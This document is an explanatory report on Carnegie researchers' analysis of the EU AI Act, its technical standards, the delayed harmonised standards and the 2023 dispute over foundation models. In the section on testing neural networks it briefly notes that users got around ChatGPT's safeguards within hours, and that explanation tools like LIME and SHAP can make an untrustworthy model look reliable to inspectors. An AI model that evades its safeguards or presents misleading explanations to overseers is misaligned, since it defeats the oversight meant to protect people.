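# Carnegie analysis of the EU AI Act, its technical standards and the general-purpose AI code, 2023–2025

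## How the AI Act uses technical standards, and who wrote about it at Carnegie

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties applying in stages. The Act bans a few practices, requires certain systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most software alone. Many of its detailed rules concern high-risk systems, meaning AI for uses the Act lists as risky, such as medical devices, hiring or education. Before a company (the "provider") puts such a system on the market, it must make sure the system meets a set of requirements.

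Between December 2022 and 2025, several researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and its Brussels centre, Carnegie Europe, wrote about how the AI Act would work. Hadrien Pouget paid most attention to the technical standards from which companies are meant to learn what the Act's requirements mean in practice. Pouget worried that workable standards did not exist and might not be feasible, a concern that arises from how EU product law divides work between legislators and engineers.

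### A broad duty and a detailed standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the Commission explains in a document on the European Ombudsman's website. The law sets the required result, and engineers work out how to achieve it and how to check that a product meets it.

For example, Article 14 of the Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine produced it. How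 much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context. The Act is precise in one case, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Elsewhere the provider has to decide what "effectively" means. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 makes clear that a recruiter must be able to overrule the ranking, but not whether a recruiter who overrules three of four hundred rankings is overseeing the software effectively, or how to test this. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives this wording as an example of deliberately open language, along with the requirement that data have "appropriate statistical properties".

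A standard should narrow this question down, and the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published shortly after the Act became law, sets out what the Commission's in-house scientists expected from the one on oversight. They doubted that anyone could prescribe the right measures for every system in advance, since these range from user interfaces to staff training. They wanted the standard to specify how a provider chooses, implements and tests its measures, with real people taking part in the tests where necessary. That would give the company with the ranking software a procedure to follow and give an inspector results to check.

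### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The Commission asks standards bodies to write these standards, after consulting them and getting the approval of EU governments. The bodies may refuse, but according to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg in *Standard Setting* (2022), they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the deadline. The Commission adopted its request for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the final law appeared, and issued a revised one in 2025. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that are independent of the EU institutions. It covers ten subjects, listed in the Commission's *General FAQ*: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

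CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Its experts join through the national standards bodies. Neither organization pays them, and a code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if whoever pays their salary and travel wants otherwise. They may not disclose the contents of working drafts, and they must reach consensus before a text can advance. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on drafts but write none of the text.

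Where they can, the experts build on international standards from ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, but this often doesn't work for AI. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up an AI management system, but its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. The Joint Research Centre described a wider mismatch, in which international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act addresses risks to individuals' health, safety and rights.

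A complete draft goes to the national standards bodies twice. In the first round, the "enquiry", they vote and send comments, which may well contradict each other. The drafters can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk that country voting against the standard later, or remove the disputed material. Pouget and colleagues note that removing material may mean the standard no longer covers everything the Commission requested. In the second round, the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the text. If they reject it, it can go back for more drafting. If they accept it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee.

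After a standard is published, the Commission must assess whether it fits both the request and the law. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, with an annex showing which clause corresponds to which legal requirement. The standard has no special effect under the Act until this citation, which makes it a harmonised standard in the full legal sense.

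EN 18286, the first of the standards to be published, covers quality management, meaning how a provider governs, documents and controls its work on a system throughout the system's life. The two organisations approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by 30 July. The citation in the Official Journal followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Between publication and citation, a company that followed EN 18286 to the letter had no more formal protection than a competitor that had written its own procedures, although CEN-CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), "This standard changes everything".

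### What a provider gains, and what happens without a standard

This protection is called the presumption of conformity. If a product complies with a cited standard, regulators and courts assume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Under Article 40, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page reproduces, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so complying with a cited standard on logging would not help a provider whose human oversight is in doubt.

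Standards remain voluntary. A provider may interpret the Act itself, with help from lawyers, handbooks or an industry guide, and make its own case that people can effectively oversee its system, but the burden of showing this stays with the provider. The rules are a little stricter where the Commission has adopted common specifications, which are technical rules it can set when the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. Common specifications bring the same presumption as a cited standard, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

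Whether a provider uses standards can also determine who examines its system before it goes on sale. Article 43 sets out the rules (European Commission, *Article 43*), and lawmakers partly rewrote it in 2026.

| System | Who checks it before sale | If the provider does not follow harmonised standards or common specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider prefers | A notified body must do it |
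| Other uses on the Act's list, such as hiring or education | The provider itself | The provider still does it, but without the presumption |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law prescribes, with the AI requirements added | The manufacturer loses any option in that law to avoid an outside check by applying standards |

A notified body is an organisation that authorities have designated to assess products against EU law. For a biometric system, it reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A body that already assesses medical devices can also assess the AI in them if it meets certain conditions and applies for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

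The middle row of the table covers seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In those areas, a system needs no outside approval before launch, and the first independent check may come from a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on the market. The authority can investigate a system that seems to present a risk and order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 79* page. A provider would most want the presumption of conformity during such an investigation.

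In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed two parts of this arrangement. Partly because the standards were late, it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office now supervises, with exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

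### The second track, for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, can do many different tasks, so there is no single intended use to test them against. They have separate rules, which took shape in the negotiations of late 2023, and the most capable models carry extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. Harmonised standards could in principle cover these models too, since Article 40 mentions them by name, but the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves them out. Until such standards exist, a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025 after a drafting process run by the AI Office, shows providers one way to comply. Providers may rely on the code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but a recital of the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice, unlike cited standards, do not grant a presumption of conformity.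 A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model still has to meet the high-risk requirements for the tool.

### The authors

Pouget was a research assistant in computer science at Oxford, where he published papers on how to test and evaluate machine-learning systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Hadrien Pouget* page. He then took a degree in technology policy at Cambridge and became an associate fellow in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, which he has since left. His technical background shows in his writing, where he tends to ask whether anyone knows how to measure what a requirement calls for.

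Ranj Zuhdi, co-author of the 2024 article, is a consultant on software quality and regulation who specialises in AI and in software that counts as a medical device. Many of the article's comparisons come from the medical-device industry, which has long worked under detailed safety standards.

Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe works on European security and new technologies, with little focus on the engineering. She wrote about the politics of the Act, Europe's place between the United States and China, and later the EU's turn toward deregulation.

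Carnegie states in its publications that it takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the arguments about the AI Act belong to Pouget, Zuhdi and Csernatoni.

Pouget wrote an explainer on standard setting for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie lists it under December 2022 as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2022). Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute updated it in 2025. It is still among the clearest accounts of the procedure, but anything in it about events after Pouget's version comes from Holtman and Emborg, neither of whom worked for Carnegie.

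The main texts by Carnegie authors, in order of date:

- December 2022: Pouget, *Standard Setting*, for the Future of Life Institute
- January 2023: Pouget, *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, in the online magazine Lawfare
- 5 March 2024: Pouget and Zuhdi, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Carnegie Endowment
- March 2024: Csernatoni, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Carnegie Europe
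- May 2025: Csernatoni, *The EU's AI Power Play*, Carnegie Europe

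## The warning that workable AI standards did not exist, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, before CEN and CENELEC had started drafting, *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards* (Pouget 2023) argued that the standards the Act depended on might be impossible to write. They had to be strict enough to protect people and flexible enough to permit innovation, at a time when the United States and China seemed readier to let developers go ahead without them. They also had to be "objectively verifiable", meaning that an inspector could check compliance without relying on personal judgement. Pouget doubted that any standard could do all this for neural networks, the technology behind most recent advances in AI, because nobody knew how to make them reliable or test whether they were.

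### Why neural networks are hard to test

A neural network can learn the wrong thing from its examples. Pouget mentions image classifiers that learned to recognise the background of a photo instead of the object in it, and others that relied on patterns in the pixels too faint for people to see. Researchers found the second problem only when someone thought to test for it. That makes it hard to write a standard for "robustness" or "accuracy", since a list of tests covers only the failures people have already imagined. OpenAI had worked to stop ChatGPT from producing dangerous content, but users got around this within hours of its release.

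If nobody could guarantee that a system would behave well, the draft Act's fallback was that people should be able to understand and overrule it. Pouget thought this had the same problem. A 2020 study had shown that LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools for explaining individual decisions, could make an untrustworthy model look reliable. If a standard required such a tool, an inspector could confirm that it had been used but would learn little about the model.

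Pouget allowed that existing tools might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses, and that standards on monitoring and record-keeping would help regulators find bad systems. But he thought it unlikely that anyone could write adequate standards for neural networks in high-risk uses, and he warned that risk management paperwork could create false confidence.

This was probably too sweeping, and some of the evidence against it comes from Pouget's own later article with Zuhdi. They report that between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU law, although no standard covered the AI in them. More than half were for radiology. Regulators felt able to judge these devices because each did one narrow job and had learned from a well-defined set of data. Medical devices are not low-risk, so a narrow task may matter more than low stakes. But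 this worked because experts judged each device individually, a slow process that standards are supposed to make less necessary.

### Three ways it could go

In the first of three possible outcomes Pouget described, CEN and CENELEC would write weak standards based on the imperfect tests available, and dangerous systems would pass. He thought this might be the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to the standards bodies, where industry has a lot of influence.

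In the second, the standards would be unhelpful or unfinished. Pouget's example of an unhelpful text was the risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST was preparing, which called for organisations to plan and document their responses to the biggest risks without specifying what those responses should be. Vague European drafts would also have to pass a review by Ernst & Young consultants, who checked for the Commission whether standards were objectively verifiable. The consultants might keep rejecting drafts or let a vague one through, or the Act might take effect before the standards were ready. Unless the Commission then wrote its own rules, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities would have to decide case by case, at great expense and with inconsistent results.

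In the third, the EU would keep its requirements even if many neural networks could not meet them. Developers would have to convince regulators that their system was good enough, or use something simpler. Pouget didn't regard this as a failure, because he argued that a system that falls short of the minimum should change.

He also wrote that things seemed to be heading this way for neural networks, barring a leap in knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that weak standards might be the most likely result. He probably expected the committees to produce weak standards if nobody intervened, but thought the law implied strict requirements if the EU took it seriously.

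### Should engineers be deciding this?

In April 2023 Pouget took up a different problem in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Even if engineers could write precise AI standards, it was unclear whether they should. The US standard for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. Leaving such details to engineers is uncontroversial because people agree on what a car seat is for. But the Commission's request for AI standards also covered whether a dataset is "representative", and Pouget asked whether this was a mathematical, legal or moral question. A committee that picks a formula for representativeness in effect settles the legal and moral questions along with the mathematical one.

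Pouget's answer was to expect less of standards. Medicine has standards, but it also relies on regulators to approve new drugs and on courts to hear expert witnesses when a patient sues. A doctor who followed the standard may still be liable. Similarly, an AI standard could list possible measures of bias without setting a pass mark, though Pouget wondered whether even a list might be too much.

This is more moderate than his position in January, because a standard doesn't have to guarantee safety if other institutions catch what it misses. But the comparison with medicine is limited, because a new drug needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it, while the Act lets providers assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves.

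### Putting a hiring tool through a risk assessment

The March 2024 article compares AI with industries that have had safety standards for decades. The first challenge it identifies is risk assessment. In those industries, a manufacturer lists the ways its product could cause harm, rates each by severity and likelihood, and places it on a grid. The manufacturer's policy then determines which parts of the grid are acceptable and which call for changes to the product.

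Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and regularly gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. The grid below uses the article's sample levels and adds a fatal software error for comparison.

| Likelihood | Negligible (no injury, or brief discomfort) | Moderate (minor injury that needs treatment) | Significant (serious injury, lasting impairment or death) |
|---|---|---|---|
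| Very likely | Hiring software marks women down | | |
| Possible | | | |
| Unlikely | | | Hospital software miscalculates a dose and a patient dies |

The likelihood is easy to rate because the bias shows up all the time, but nobody is injured, so the severity can only be "negligible", the same as for a headset that pinches. A company that followed the table literally could conclude that systematic discrimination hardly needs attention. Pouget and Zuhdi present these as sample levels for health and safety, and argue that nothing comparable exists for rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights, and courts usually decide how serious a violation is. Companies that follow ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, or its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, are supposed to set criteria for acceptable risk but get little help in choosing them. According to the article,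 the experts at CEN and CENELEC didn't want to set such thresholds either, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority.

Pouget and Zuhdi therefore wanted the Commission to issue guidelines or common specifications. These could define levels of severity for different rights, and the Commission could work with civil society on what is acceptable. As an illustration, they suggested that a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups could trigger further investigation of a job evaluation system, with a much lower threshold for systems that decide access to medical care.

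If men average 70 points and women 56, the hiring software reaches the trigger. But much depends on what the Commission decides to measure. Suppose women average 63, only 10 percent less than men, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the employer interviews everyone above 85. About one man in 15 would get an interview, and one woman in 72. The American "four-fifths rule", which Pouget mentions in the Ada Lovelace article as a precedent, would catch this disparity because it compares the share of each group selected.

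The article appeared shortly before the European Parliament approved the final Act, so some of its details come from earlier drafts. It cites a version from June 2023 that let the Commission write common specifications to address concerns about fundamental rights. The Act adopted in 2024 kept this power only as a fallback, and the gap in guidance remained. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining the word. The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, mainly public bodies, plus banks and insurers that assess customers. For a private employer's hiring software, the provider does most of the risk assessment.

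Some critics reject the use of technical standards for fundamental rights altogether. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites two academics, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who say the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, said a company can complete every step a standard prescribes for finding and correcting bias in data and still sell a system that discriminates.

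Shrishak's objection is strong against a standard used as a pass mark, but weaker against the trigger that Pouget and Zuhdi proposed, which would start an investigation and would not clear anyone. Someone still has to decide what happens after the investigation, and the article doesn't settle that.

### Safety levels for machines, tiers of transparency for AI

The second challenge is deciding what to do about a risk once a company has found it. For electronic safety systems, the international standard IEC 61508 provides a fairly complete answer. The engineer works out how bad a failure would be and assigns one of four "safety integrity levels". The level determines how well the system must perform, and a table lists the measures for each level. Carmakers and medical device companies have their own versions. The Commission's common specifications can be just as exact. Those for HIV and Covid-19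 tests set out how many experiments to run, who should administer the test and what results count as a pass.

Pouget and Zuhdi found nothing like this for AI. The Joint Research Centre had reviewed eight of the most promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor on maturity and detail. It also expected compliance with nearly all of them to be hard to check. The software part of IEC 61508 advises against any use of AI in safety-critical systems.

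The article's most encouraging example is IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from a professional association of engineers. It defines five measurable tiers of transparency for each audience, such as users or auditors. But the standard doesn't link the tiers to risk, so the maker of the hiring software would not know which one it needs. One requirement is a function that gives the user a brief, immediate explanation of what the system just did. A message reading "Score 61: limited experience" might well qualify, even if experience had little to do with the score. IEEE 7001 also could not have served as a harmonised standard, because it comes from neither CEN nor CENELEC.

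The paper traces the gap to how engineers check software. They can take ordinary software apart like an engine, test each piece and then test the pieces together. A machine-learning system is more like a human body. Nobody designed it part by part, so developers have to observe what it does and hope their tests resemble real use. Waymo and Cruise had each driven their autonomous cars more than a million miles, but unacceptable accidents still happened.

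The adopted Act partly supports the warning. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring them. The final wording on transparency differs from the draft that Pouget and Zuhdi quote, but it still requires only that a system be "sufficiently" transparent.

The two authors were less pessimistic than Pouget had been alone. They thought precise standards were very difficult to write, but they recommended getting closer by stating exactly which technologies and uses each standard covers, adapting general standards to each industry, and hiring people who understand AI to work at the authorities that would have to fill the gaps.

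Others think usable standards are achievable, and their best evidence is EN 18286, on quality management. In a statement published by CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts helped write the standard, welcomed it as turning legal requirements into processes that can be verified. That description is fair, but an inspector can verify that a company has a procedure for testing its software without learning whether the tests are any good. Pouget never doubted that people could write standards for documentation and monitoring. Accuracy, robustness and acceptable risk are harder to standardise.

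### Who sits on the committee

Pouget feared weak standards partly because of industry's influence, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to measure. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the group searched the internet, mainly LinkedIn, for people who claimed to be involved. Of the 143 it found, 55 percent worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Csernatoni later cited the group's report.

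The European Commission, however, told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. In January 2025 it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Neither the questionnaire nor the earlier count is very reliable. The earlier count covers people who advertise their role online, and the questionnaire depends on how people described themselves, so some consultants may have answered as independents.

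The numbers also don't show that a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who backed the same view and turned out to have the same manager. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

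However, an association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The Commission also rejected at least one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, of the kind that Hallensleben says large companies favour.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the Ombudsman about secrecy. The Commission replied that it held no record of the experts' employers and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

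### From early 2025 to December 2027

When Pouget wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the standards were due in early 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. They used a checklist written for outside consultants, because the Commission had decided not to rely on the consultants this time. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. The reviewers found problems with how the standards fitted together, their structure and scope, and the level of detail in the technical requirements. Pouget and Zuhdi had warned of a problem similar to the last one.

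Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 European organisations developing AI, including Mistral and Helsing, still expected the standards soon. In March 2025 their *European AI Standards* described them as "soon to be harmonized". In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In November, at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission stressed how urgent the work had become, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

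The Commission could have used common specifications, as Pouget and Zuhdi had suggested. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Legislators used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring, had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days before that, on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of such systems gained 16 months, to December 2027, and makers of regulated products gained a year, to August 2028.

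EN 18286 reached the Official Journal in October 2026, well over a year after the original target. Other standards were further behind. The draft on risk management, which Pouget and Zuhdi considered the backbone for the Act's other requirements, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on logging (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) are dated July 2026. The plan for human oversight seems to have changed. The risk management draft refers to a companion standard on "logging, transparency and human oversight", but that standard's title now mentions only logging.

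The delay alone doesn't show that Pouget was right about feasibility. He and Zuhdi wrote that standards usually take about three years, so even a routine project starting with the Commission's request in May 2023 might have finished around May 2026. The drafts' contents are better evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its advice on fundamental rights is in an annex that companies are free to ignore. If this text becomes final, the maker of the hiring software will still decide for itself how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, as it would have in 2024.

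This most resembles the second of Pouget's three outcomes, in which the standards are unfinished or too vague to help. He did not foresee that the EU would postpone the duties, which has so far spared regulators the case-by-case decisions he predicted. There is little sign of the third outcome, since the postponement lets companies keep selling high-risk systems without meeting the requirements. The first is still possible, because the Commission has yet to decide whether a risk management standard that lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable is good enough to cite.

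## The dispute over foundation models in late 2023

The Act's high-risk rules, and the standards meant to explain them, are based on what a system is for. That left open what to do about general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which negotiators then called foundation models. In November 2023, disagreement over this question nearly stopped the law from being adopted.

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed few demands on developers of foundation models. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to these models. It left the details to a later act because governments disagreed, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the final deal. By June 2023 the European Parliament wanted much more. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health,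 safety, rights and democracy and involve independent experts, and those making generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted data they used. Negotiators tried to reconcile these positions in the trilogue, the closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. They had little time, because the European elections of June 2024 could delay an unfinished law by many months.

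### Pouget's hopes for the American order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days later, in *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*, Pouget (2023) argued that the order could make agreement in Europe easier.

Some governments feared that rules made only in Europe would hold back young companies such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, favouring their American competitors. They also suspected that the leading US companies were calling for strict rules to build a "regulatory moat" against smaller rivals. Some Europeans doubted that the United States would ever restrain its own industry.

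Pouget thought the order resolved that last doubt. American labs had previously made only voluntary commitments, but the order required developers of advanced systems to share information with the government, so the EU would not be acting alone. The order could also help European negotiators, who were struggling to define which models to regulate. They could borrow its technical definition of potentially "dual-use" models, or its list of what companies had to report.

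In line with his earlier warning about standards, he also suggested copying the order's flexibility. Legislators could put the structure of the rules into the Act and let the Commission add details through delegated acts, which supplement or amend less essential parts of a law, or implementing acts, which set out how to apply it.

### From a walkout to a stalemate

Opposition hardened within days. On 9 November, some governments objected in a Council working group to any regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* The next day, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would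 have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance when he left the meeting. By the following Wednesday he put it at 50 percent, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under this proposal, every developer would have to publish a model card describing what the model can and cannot do. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and lawmakers could add them only after an observation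 period, repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment. The three governments also rejected a two-tier approach, with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

France, Germany and Italy have almost half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block a text in the Council.

The two sides met again on 27 November and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct if it came with basic legal duties, and if models posing systemic risks had to follow binding rules. They also offered criteria that could change with the technology, and an exemption for models used in fundamental research. The Spanish presidency said it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

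### The case for regulating uses

The three governments wanted to protect their start-ups, but their better argument was that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the law should regulate those. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that this was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023)). The Commission had built its 2021 proposal on the same idea. The same model can draft birthday speeches and rank job applicants, and a rule for hiring software covers the second use whichever model the software runs on. The complaint about untested norms also had some merit, because nobody knew much about testing neural networks.

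But a small company that builds hiring software on GPT-4 cannot inspect the training data or repair a bias in the model, so it depends on what the model's developer tells it, even though it carries the legal duties for the finished product. The three governments wanted model cards to provide this information, without initially penalising a developer who left something out. Voss replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was already asking for (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

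Some dangers also fall outside any list of uses. A general chatbot that helps someone with a cyberattack, for example, is not a hiring tool or a medical device. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* makes the related point that systemic risks are not tied to one application, so adding them to the Act broadened its risk-based approach without abandoning it.

The governments' opposition to two tiers is harder to understand, because a high enough threshold would have spared smaller European developers the strictest rules. According to Euronews, the governments said customers might trust small European providers less if the rules bound only the big, mostly American ones. They may also have hoped that Mistral and Aleph Alpha would grow past the threshold.

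### What the negotiators agreed in December

The final trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for foundation models within the first 22 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on surveillance and security, and reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

| | Three governments, 18 November | Parliament, 27 November | Deal, 8 December |
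|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Model cards under a code of conduct | A code plus basic legal duties, such as giving technical information to companies that build on the model | Technical documentation, compliance with copyright law and a detailed summary of training content |
| Most powerful models | Nothing extra | Binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity and energy reporting |
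| Oversight | A governance body, with no sanctions at first | Possibly an AI Office that examines documents and evaluates models | An AI Office in the Commission, with fines for breaches |

Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and the table supports this. The codes were kept only as a stopgap until harmonised standards were available, which MEPs had insisted on, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Open-source models were exempt unless they posed systemic risks or were part of a high-risk system.

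Negotiators used the number of arithmetic operations in training to decide which models belonged in the upper tier. They discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 and chose 10^25. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register (2023), had set its main reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer can estimate its total by multiplying the speed of its chips by the time they run. With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, it would cross the European threshold after about 29 days and the American one after about 290. Crossing the American threshold triggered a duty to report to the government, while crossing the European one brought all the extra duties of the upper tier.

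A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This flexibility matters because training compute is a crude measure of a model's capabilities. Smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones in 2023, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that a compute threshold would "decay over time". The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page.

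### Did the American order help?

The order did little to reassure the governments that most needed it. When France, Germany and Italy looked abroad for a model seventeen days after Pouget's commentary, they cited the G7's voluntary principles and did not mention the order. It may have had some effect on Parliament. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, spoke of an "urge to come to an agreement" while foreign governments were acting, and the order was among the initiatives he meant.

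In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) later reported a French reading of the order that was nearly the opposite of his own. The order required American cloud companies to tell their government when foreigners trained powerful models. A commission appointed by the French government saw this requirement as an attempt to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget noted that the commission seemed unimpressed by the reporting duties the order imposed on American developers.

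The reassurance also didn't last. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and a new order of June 2026 calls for developers to submit their models to a voluntary review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pouget recognized the weakness, writing that the order could only use powers the government already had and that legislation from Congress remained crucial, but his headline still overstated what an executive order could do.

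Pouget's drafting advice held up better. His proposal to leave details to later, legally binding acts was not new, as the Council had already chosen an implementing act in 2022, and Parliament disliked the idea. On 15 November Benifei said that leaving foundation models to implementing acts might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Legislators eventually wrote the main duties into the Act and left much of the detail for later, but most of that detail went into a voluntary code of practice rather than the binding acts Pouget had proposed. As for borrowed definitions, the Act and the order both count training operations, but researchers had already suggested this in the summer of 2023, so the Act's use of the measure can't be credited entirely to the order.

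### How close France came to sinking the Act

In July 2024 Pouget wrote that France "almost sank" the Act when it tried to weaken the rules for powerful models. He attributed this to a fear that talk of catastrophic risk would justify barriers to entry and leave AI to the dominant companies, most of them American. President Emmanuel Macron had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, and had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018. Mistral, which released many of its models openly, suited both aims. Pouget took the French position seriously, but thought France still had to convince others that it was not just protecting its own companies.

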